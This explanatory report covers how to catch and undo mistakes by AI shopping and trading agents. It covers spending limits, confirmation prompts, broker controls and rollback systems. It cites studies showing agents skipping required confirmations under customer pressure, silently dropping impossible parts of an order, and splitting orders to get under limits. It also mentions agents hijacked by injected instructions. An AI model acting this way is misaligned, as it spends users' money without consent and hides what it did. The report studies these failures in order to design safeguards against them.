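Q = median quantity in the last 10 orders for this item
P = catalogue price
value = quantity × higher of (price, P)
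        (if P is missing, use price)

if value > $2,000: reject
if this month's spending + value > $5,000: reject
if Q or P is missing: ask the principal
if quantity > 3 × Q: ask the principal
if price > 1.2 × P: ask the principal

if the principal was asked and did not approve: stop
add value to this month's spending
place order
```

Both dollar limits are hard blocks. Only the principal can change them, and only on a settings page the agent cannot reach. The tests that lead to a question are soft blocks.

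| Proposed order | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 boxes at $41 | $492 | The program places the order |
| 40 boxes at $40 | $1,600 | It asks, because the quantity is four times the usual |
| 10 boxes at $60 | $600 | It asks, because the price is 50% above the catalogue's |
| 100 boxes at $40 | $4,000 | It rejects the order |
| 20 boxes at $40, with $4,500 already spent | $800 | It rejects the order, because the month's total would be $5,300 |

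The program uses the median because one bad order can distort an average. If nine past orders are for 10 boxes and one is mistakenly for 100, the average is 19 but the median is still 10. With the average, the agent could order 57 boxes before the quantity test flagged the order.

The catalogue price should come from somewhere other than the shop's own page, or a pricing mistake there would also change the reference.

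An office can choose the soft limits by testing them on its own past orders. If the quantity limit would have flagged 8 of the last 200 genuine orders, the principal can expect a needless question on about 4% of orders and may prefer a looser limit.

When the program asks for confirmation, it should show the principal the item, the usual quantity and the total cost, and have them type the quantity. A bare "OK" button would have the same weakness as Citigroup's warning window.

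### Wrong instructions and agents' slips

The program should compare the order with the instruction before applying these limits, because a principal's mistake needs a different response from an agent's.

| Instruction | Proposed order | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order 10 boxes" | 40 boxes | The agent slipped | Return the order to the agent |
| "Order 40 boxes" | 40 boxes | The principal may have mistyped | Ask the principal |
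| "Order 40 boxes" | 10 boxes | The agent replaced an unusual number with the usual one | Ask the principal about the 40 |
| "Order more paper" | 40 boxes | The agent chose an unusual quantity | Ask the principal |

If the agent has made a slip, the right number is already on record, so the program can reject the order without asking the principal. Asking could even make things worse, because a principal who remembers ordering paper may approve the request without noticing the number. If the agent gets the order wrong a second time, the program should stop and report the failure.

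An agent needs a reference value from outside the instruction to detect a principal's typing error. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, a 2026 paper on an AI system for managing inventory, describes an example. The user gave a figure of 90 days, but the system had stored a figure of 30 days from earlier in the conversation, so it asked which was right.

Agents' own mistakes include using the right tool with the wrong inputs, such as an incorrect table name. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, found this type of error among more than 3,600 failures.

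One way to prevent such slips is to keep the language model from copying important numbers. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that pauses to ask the user for card details and tests the card number with a checksum, a calculation on the digits that catches most of the user's typing errors. It then stores the number, and later steps read the stored copy instead of having the model write it out again. The checksum test doesn't work for quantities, because 10 and 100 are equally valid.

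### Alarms and approval prompts

Most alarms will be false if slips are rare, even with a very good test. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders contain slips, and a test catches 95% of slips but flags 1% of good orders. On average, it will catch 9.5 slips and flag 99.9 of the 9,990 good orders, so fewer than 10 of about 109 alarms will be real.

If b is the share of orders with slips, c the share of slips the test catches and f the share of good orders it flags, then:

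Share of alarms that are real = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here that is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. The table shows other tests on the same 10,000 orders.

| Test | Slips caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of good orders | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 10 | 99.9 | 9.1% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
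| Catches 95.8%, flags 10% | 9.6 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 50%, flags none | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Asks about every order | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

Catching the last 5% of slips barely changes how believable an alarm is. Cutting false alarms by nine-tenths makes almost half of them real.

The rates of 95.8% and 10% come from *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), which presents a program that checks an AI agent's computer commands before they run and tests it on 9,930 commands. Two of its checks, one of a command's syntax and one of whether the program it calls exists, together caught half of all errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from a check of the options that follow a command. Error rates will differ for purchases, but it is useful to divide the checks in the same way. A check that never flags a good order can block orders automatically, while one that often does should only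 prompt a question about the order.

Asking the principal to approve every order catches slips only if the principal reads the requests carefully. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 requests takes about 56 hours, while reviewing the 109 alarms from the selective test takes 36 minutes. If the principal would notice 80% of slips among the 109 alarms but only 20% among the 10,000 requests, the selective test stops 7.6 slips and approving every order stops two. Those percentages are guesses, but clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them per visit.

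The burden depends on how many alarms one person receives. A household that places 20 orders a week would get about 11 alarms a year, one of them real, which is tolerable. An employee who oversees agents for 100 such households would get more than 1,000 a year.

An agent does not need to ask about every alarm. If 8.7% of alarms catch a real error and each error wastes the whole order, the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is $139 on a $1,600 order and 87 cents on a $10 order. Below some order value, the agent can make the purchase without asking and list it in a weekly report.

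Human approval may also be too slow for trading. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was unrealistic to have people review agents' trades at the speed agents work, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). The Bank is considering kill switches and circuit breakers instead. A delay of a few minutes would do little harm when an action isn't urgent, such as an order for printer paper or most of Lobstar Wilde's gifts.

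### Robinhood's controls and FINRA's position

Robinhood began offering trading agents to all its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026. Before that, customers had to connect their own agents. More than 150,000 had opened accounts for such agents by then, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

Each agent trades from a separate account, so it can normally spend only what the customer puts there. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each trade. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says these approvals are on by default. But Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for people who connect outside agents, warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

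The help page also lists the tools an agent can use, which supply several possible reference values, including current prices, the previous close, past orders and the account's total value. One tool simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool places the order. The page lists no requirement to run the simulation first. Even if the agent runs it, the warnings go to the agent, which may have made the mistake.

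For shopping, Robinhood (2026) issues the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. Customers can also choose to approve every purchase. The card's limit is a hard block on total spending, but it does not enforce limits the customer gives in conversation. One of Robinhood's examples is a request for cake ingredients costing no more than $50. If the agent misread $50 as $500 and the card had a $1,000 limit, the payment would go through unless the customer had turned on approvals.

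Robinhood's agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day by late September, or about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts. If a test of every transaction wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, customers would get about 300,000 false alarms a day, or two per account. The 30 million may include requests for data as well as trades, in which case fewer of the false alarms would be about trades.

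The company told Adoni that customers are solely responsible for what their agents do. A legal commentary on LexBlog notes that such terms do not settle the regulatory questions, including who counts as the investment adviser when an autonomous system recommends or places a customer's trades.

FINRA has not written special rules for agents. Its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider four things:

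- how to monitor which systems and data an agent can reach
- where a person should oversee it
- how to track its actions and decisions
- how to restrict what it can do.

FINRA gives no thresholds for any of these. Ruppert lists trade-execution agents among six kinds that member firms are starting to explore, and stresses that these observations create no new requirements.

The Market Access Rule still applies to an agent's orders, but a mistaken order for 100 shares instead of 10 may be far below any limit the broker has set. Only a limit based on the customer's own instructions or habits would catch the mistake.

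### How often models ask first

AI companies also train their models to ask for confirmation before consequential actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described confirmation prompts before critical actions for Operator, an agent released in January 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how well newer models follow such a policy when they operate a computer.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
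|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The card does not define the scores. If they are the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without asking in about 2 of every 100 financial transactions. The scores do not measure whether the user would have noticed an error. A model that asks about every payment gets a perfect score, even if the user approves every request without reading it.

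OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions and take other potentially destructive actions in realistic tests. Astra is also more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result. OpenAI warns in its guide for developers that this can make the model stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

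Some models skip a required confirmation when customers are impatient. *Concordat* (2026) used simulated customers to put pressure on customer service agents that had to get a clear yes before changing anything. An agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and one running on OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, neither the standard agent nor the paper's own version broke the rule.

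The paper's version made no unconfirmed changes, even under pressure. Its software mostly withheld the tools for changing records until the customer had said yes. The researchers also had to add instructions telling the agent that a customer's impatience was neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer the customer to someone else.

The underlying benchmark did not detect the violations, so an agent can do well on a customer service test while often breaking its confirmation rule.

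Current models comply when a person rejects an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 retail cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action.

| Model | Completed after approval | Acted after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
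| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

With 100 cases per model, the true rate of acting after a rejection could still be as high as 3.7%. The models received the decision at a fixed point, so the experiment did not test whether they would have requested one.

Telling a model about a numerical limit helps, but less than enforcing it. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which AI agents traded goods, and checked purchases against a limit of 80% of the normal price for that type of item. Of the purchases it could check, 70.7% met the limit when the agents were given no targets, compared with 94.8% when they were. The targets covered more than price, so the price instruction may not explain the whole improvement. Even with targets, about 1 in 19 of these purchases broke the limit. A program like the one for printer paper could have blocked all of them.

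### Whether models notice a faulty instruction

An AI agent is more likely to stop at a problem if its tools show the problem plainly. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that rest on a false assumption, such as a customer asking an agent to cancel "my reservation" when two reservations match the name. Most of 36 earlier agents acted on the reservation they could see when the search result showed only one and indicated the second through a count, but most stopped when the result listed both.

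The newest Claude and GPT models did much better. They always opened the second record and then never acted on the mistaken assumption. But Zhao and colleagues prove that if the search gives the same result whether there is one match or two, any model will be just as likely to act without asking when there are two as when there is one.

For a purchasing agent, this suggests showing the usual quantity next to the requested one instead of just marking the order as unusual. The study did not test quantities, so this benefit is a guess.

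Some agents carry on when part of an instruction is impossible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to order six laptops with a configuration that makes no sense. The agent may place the order without the configuration and not report the omission. In most such cases, the model's written reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the problem. This is another reason to compare every term of the order with the instruction, since checking only the quantity would not reveal the missing configuration.

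Letting an agent ask questions can also make it perform worse. *Drift-Bench* (2026) gave agents faulty instructions and compared their work with and without the option to ask for clarification. In one case, an agent that could not ask worked around an empty response from another program and finished the task, while the agent that could ask gave up after an error. In another, the option to ask led to repeated formatting errors in the agent's commands. These are individual cases, but they are some evidence for having a separate program decide when to ask the principal a question.

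None of these experiments measures how often a model detects an extra zero in an order. The closest evidence is a single example, in which the stock management system flagged 90 days when it had stored 30. Until someone measures this, relying on a fixed limit is safer, with the model's own error detection as a second check.

### Errors that pass every check

Many instructions, such as "Send the contract to Sam", contain no quantity or price to check, and a past average does not help if the agent picks the wrong Sam. Sometimes the program can instead count how many people will receive an email or how many files a command will delete. A limit of 20 files would stop an agent from deleting 5,000, but not from deleting one important file.

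Even when an action includes a number to check, the number may be normal but the action may affect the wrong person. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also checked a street the real customer knew, agents completed tasks about as often as they did with only one such customer.

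A program can make a similar check by asking about any recipient the principal has never paid before. This works for rent and regular suppliers, but it would have been useless for Lobstar Wilde, which gave its tokens to strangers on purpose. The check also misses a payment to the wrong regular supplier.

The way an agent identifies a record affects whether its mistakes are visible. In Althoubi's tests of code editing, failures were visible when commands quoted the text to be changed, but commands that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error after the text shifted by one line. Similarly, an agent that orders "the third item in the list" can get the wrong item if the shop adds a product, whereas a product code would match either the right item or nothing.

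A sell order entered instead of a buy order also passes price and size checks. Comparing the order with the customer's instruction catches the error if the agent made it, but nothing in the procedure catches it if the customer typed "sell" by mistake.

An agent can also get around a limit without meaning to, by splitting an order. If the program rejects an order for 100 boxes of paper, the agent may try to finish its task by placing five orders for 20. Each costs $800, which is below the level that triggers a question. Together they cost $4,000, which is under the monthly cap if the office has spent less than $1,000 so far. In 2018, Citigroup's staff split an order for much the same reason after an exchange rejected it for exceeding the size limit.

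The program can catch this by applying the quantity limit to everything ordered over the past week. The second order would bring the total to 40 boxes, four times the usual quantity, so the program would prompt the principal to confirm it. The principal may get more of these prompts in a week when the office needs extra paper.

Limits on each account also cannot detect a mistake that many agents make at once. Adoni reports that, of ten major brokers and trading platforms that let customers connect an agent, nine allow Claude. If a new version of a popular model misread a common instruction, thousands of customers could each place a slightly wrong order within their own limits. Only the broker or the exchange, which sees all the orders, could notice the pattern.

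## Undoing what an AI agent has done

If an agent's mistake passes every check, someone can still try to undo it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this a rollback and proposes systems that include both a mechanism to void or reverse an agent's action and a way for people to request it. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, but many places where agents will act have nothing similar.

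### The case for rollbacks

The most obvious use of a rollback is to reverse an action by an agent that has malfunctioned or fallen under an attacker's control. A rollback can also protect other people. If one agent sends a message that hijacks every agent that reads it, whoever runs the messaging system could delete the message before it spreads further. Rollbacks might also make new deals possible. Two people could let their agents trade on the condition that a neutral monitor will reverse the deal if one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

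Chan and colleagues point out that a rollback system, unlike a shared identity system for agents, is useful even if few others adopt it. This is true of a company's own records, but reversing a payment requires the cooperation of the recipient or of a firm that still holds the money.

Merchants may resist reversals because they make demand hard to predict. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a week from agents. If customers reverse 20 of them one week and 200 the next, the shop cannot tell how much stock to buy. Somebody also has to review the reversal requests. Mastercard expects chargebacks, which are reversals of disputed card payments, to cost $36.9 billion worldwide in 2026 and $46.1 billion in 2029, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which helps shops fight chargebacks. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage rollbacks where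 the benefits outweigh such costs. US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges.

Some harm is permanent. If an agent controls a robot and the robot injures someone, the victim can get compensation but not a rollback.

Rollbacks, like cancelled trades, create moral hazard because they give developers and users less reason to supervise an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this through insurance terms. If a mistake costs $1,000 and the policy has a $100 deductible and a 20% co-payment on the rest, the user pays $280 and the insurer $720, so the user still has a reason to be careful. An insurer could also charge more for an unreliable agent, though it would need a good measure of reliability.

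The proposal leaves open when someone should undo an action, which is the question that most of an exchange's cancellation rules address.

### Restoring, compensating and delaying

One way to undo an action is to restore a saved copy of whatever the agent changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves an agent's conversation and working files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can restart from an earlier point of its choice, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this program completed more than agents that carried on or started over. But the agents in this test received a message identifying the requirement they had failed, which may not happen after an error in ordinary use. The program can restore a deleted file but cannot take back a request that the agent has sent to an outside service.

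To restore data that an agent has changed or deleted, a system needs a copy made beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which every tool has a preparation step and a reversal step. For example, before an agent deletes a database, the tool saves the database's structure and contents. The system discards this copy once the agent's session has finished successfully, so the owner cannot use it to fix a mistake discovered the next day. The system labels payments and outside emails as unrecoverable and holds them back until every agent ahead in the queue has finished.

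Restoring a copy can also destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent wrongly changes one paragraph of a document and a colleague then improves another. Restoring the version from before the agent's change would also erase the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this with small text files in *Can You Undo It?*, and restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A program that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The colleague is in a similar position to a trader who resells shares before an exchange cancels the original purchase.

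An agent restored to an earlier state may send a payment a second time, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions. The agent may write the new request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as a separate one. To prevent this, the software has to keep a record of payments outside the state that it restores.

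When nobody can restore the original state, a compensating action may come close. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a series of steps as a unit that must either meet all its conditions or leave no invalid effects behind. For example, an agent might book a flight and then find that every hotel is full. It could cancel the flight, but if the airline keeps a $50 fee, the customer still loses that money. The method also requires a suitable compensating action for each step, and some steps have none.

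The third method is to delay the action's outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds them until it has checked the whole task against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and any policies. After the system releases an effect, the only remedy is compensation. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the methods. Its software holds back whatever it can, compensates for reversible actions if the task fails, and allows irreversible actions only when the task is ready to finish. In the paper's tests, this kept irreversible actions from taking effect early, provided that the software had classified them correctly.

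A delay only gives the software or a person time to detect an error. If an agent orders the wrong item and neither detects the mistake during the delay, the order still goes through.

### How much agents can undo

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes according to how far someone can undo their effects. A tool is a function an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends a message. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

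| Class | Meaning | What the agent may do | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent's user can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
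| R4 | Nobody can reverse the action or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible and 24% are in the two classes that are easiest to undo. These labels are drafts. One author reviewed a sample with AI help and gave 148 ratings. He agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 tools harder to undo than the draft did and six easier.

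The classes also depend on circumstances. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a more complex editor.

The researchers then tested a program that uses the classes to decide when to ask for approval. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In some runs, hidden instructions tried to hijack the agent. The researchers could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the program would have asked for approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have asked before 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the program would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

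The program catches all 11 of the extra attacks only because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data, since the request can carry that data out. When the researchers had it treat web visits as ordinary reading, it caught the same 18 attacks as the simpler rule.

The burden on users is also heavier than the small increase in requests suggests. Of the 770 runs without an attack in which agents originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Nobody measured whether users would have rejected the harmful actions or approved them out of habit. The test also used deliberate attacks, so it is weak evidence about ordinary slips such as an extra zero.

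Research on rollbacks is still sparse. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that 27 included some kind of rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

The figure of 27 is a rough estimate. Two people who independently classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. The count also combines three different abilities: correcting an agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is the most relevant to purchases and the rarest. Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on recovery, so rollback may be even less common in the field as a whole. However, its share rose from none of the works before 2025 to 9.5% of those from 2026, and several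 of the systems described above appeared after the survey.

### What makes cancellation possible

A stock exchange can cancel a trade because its members have agreed to one rulebook and a neutral official applies it. The deadline for complaints is short, the shares and money have usually not yet changed hands, and the normal price is public. The table applies these conditions to three actions an AI agent might take.

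| Condition | Card purchase | Crypto transfer | Deleted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rulebook | Mostly | No | Within one organisation |
| Neutral referee | Partly | No | Seldom needed |
| Short deadline | No, disputes can take months | No procedure | Until the backup expires |
| Gap before settlement | Usually, but goods may ship first | Only with escrow | Yes, if a copy exists |
| Public reference price | For standard goods | For the currency, not the amount | No |

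The card purchase comes closest, because the shop and the banks have all agreed to the card network's rules, and the cardholder's bank decides whether to refund the customer. That bank is less neutral than an exchange official, because the cardholder is its customer. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what a registered agent does but contain no special procedure for disputing it. If the customer complains about the item, quantity or price, the shop normally bears the loss unless it can prove that the order matched the customer's instructions. Visa also requires an order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days, whereas Nasdaq normally gives firms 30 minutes to contest a trade.

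American Express announced on 14 April 2026 that it plans to cover such mistakes itself (Fortune, 2026). Under the preliminary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026), a registered agent must first send the company a record of the purchase the customer approved. If the agent then buys something different, the customer has to try to return it before claiming. The company would cover the full price and other reasonable costs.

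This protection compares the purchase with the customer's instruction instead of a market price, so it can cover the wrong item or quantity even at a normal price. It may exclude vague instructions, such as a request for the "best" product, because nobody can verify whether the agent followed them. It would not help a customer who typed the extra zero, since the purchase would match the recorded instruction.

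An ordinary crypto transfer meets almost none of the conditions. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a widely used payment standard for agents as instant and irreversible, which suits small purchases of data but not large orders. The recipient may be a stranger who hasn't agreed to any rules, as in the Lobstar Wilde case. A public price shows what the transfer was worth, but not how much the sender meant to send.

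Escrow can supply some of what is missing. In 2025 Coinbase and Shopify introduced a system in which software holds the buyer's money. If an agent orders a $500 chair, the software sets aside $500 for the seller to collect later. The payment can be voided before the seller collects it or refunded afterwards, and the buyer can take the money back if the seller does not collect it in time. This gives the buyer and seller shared rules and a delay before settlement, but they still need someone to decide whether the order was a mistake.

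A deleted file differs from a trade because there may be no counterparty. If a backup exists and nobody has relied on the deletion, the owner can restore the file without asking anyone. A reference price would not help identify a mistaken deletion, and even an old version of the file cannot prove that the owner wanted to keep it.

A deletion can also affect other people, however. If an agent deletes a list of orders in the morning and the owner restores it in the evening, customers have still missed that day's deliveries. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends judging an undo by its consequences, not by whether the software reversed the command.

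### A clause for an agent marketplace

A marketplace where agents buy and sell standard goods could meet all five conditions. The clause below is hypothetical, and its numbers are examples.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Every buyer, seller and agent operator accepts the clause when joining |
| Reference price | The median price in the last 20 sales of the same product before the disputed order, with no more than five from any one seller |
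| Percentage | The price must be more than 30% above or below the reference price |
| Deadline | The side that made the mistake must complain within two hours; until then the marketplace holds the payment and the seller does not ship |
| Notice | The complaint gives the order number and the error, and the marketplace tells the other side within 10 minutes |
| Referee | An outside reviewer, who earns the same fee whatever the result, decides within an hour of the complaint |
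| Remedy | The reviewer moves the price to the edge of the 30% range, but the other side may cancel instead |

Suppose an office tells its agent to buy 10 boxes of paper at about $40 each. At 10:00 the agent orders them from a seller who charges $400 a box, and the marketplace holds the $4,000. The office manager notices at 10:40 and complains. The seller learns of the complaint by 10:50.

The reviewer must check the price by 11:40. The median is $40, and the office paid 900% more than that. The reviewer changes the price to $52, which is 30% above the median. The seller gets $520 and ships the paper, and the office gets $3,480 back. If the seller does not want to sell at $52, it can cancel the order, and the office gets back the full $4,000.

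The table shows the result at other prices if the seller does not cancel.

| Price per box | Distance from $40 | Final price | Extra cost for 10 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 20% above | $48 | $80 |
| $52 | 30% above | $52 | $120 |
| $60 | 50% above | $52 | $120 |
| $400 | 900% above | $52 | $120 |

The clause works the same way for sellers. If a seller's agent offers the paper at $4 instead of $40, the reviewer raises the price to $28, and the buyer can accept that or cancel. Adjusting the price helps a buyer who has already promised the paper to someone else.

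The reviewer's main job is to catch a wrong reference price. If the seller has started selling paper in packs of ten boxes under the same product code, $400 is the right price and the median of $40 is out of date. A reverse stock split causes the same problem on an exchange.

The order number matters because the other side may have no access to the agent's records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier so that anyone affected can find and challenge the action without searching the agent's full log.

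This clause would not catch an order for 100 boxes at $40, because the price is normal. The marketplace could compare the order with a record of the office's instruction, as American Express plans to do, or the office could set a quantity limit before the agent orders.

The most serious objection is that making actions easy to undo encourages abuse and carelessness. An agent can file complaints in seconds, and online shops already struggle with false claims. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), which draws on accounts from merchants and platform workers, reports that platforms settle many disputes automatically but send riskier ones to staff, especially when a customer wants a refund without returning the product. Honest users may also take less care, since the clause cuts the cost of the office's mistake from $3,600 to $120.

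False claims would be harder under this clause than under an ordinary refund policy, because the marketplace has its own record of the price and does not rely on the buyer's evidence. In a normal market, a buyer also gains nothing by overpaying on purpose, since the final price is still 30% above the median. But if a sudden shortage has raised the value of paper to $60 while the median is still $40, a buyer could order at $60 and then complain to pay only $52. The seller can prevent this by cancelling the order and selling the paper to someone else.

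Discouraging carelessness requires a further charge. The marketplace could charge the agent's operator $500 for a second successful complaint in a month and refuse a third. Chan and colleagues similarly ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on an agent's reliability. The charge would have to be high enough to make preventing errors worthwhile, but not so high that people stop reporting real mistakes.

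Even then, every seller has to wait two hours before shipping, although few orders contain a mistake. The delay matters little for printer paper but a lot for a hot meal, so a marketplace for urgent goods would do better to focus on checking orders before they are placed.
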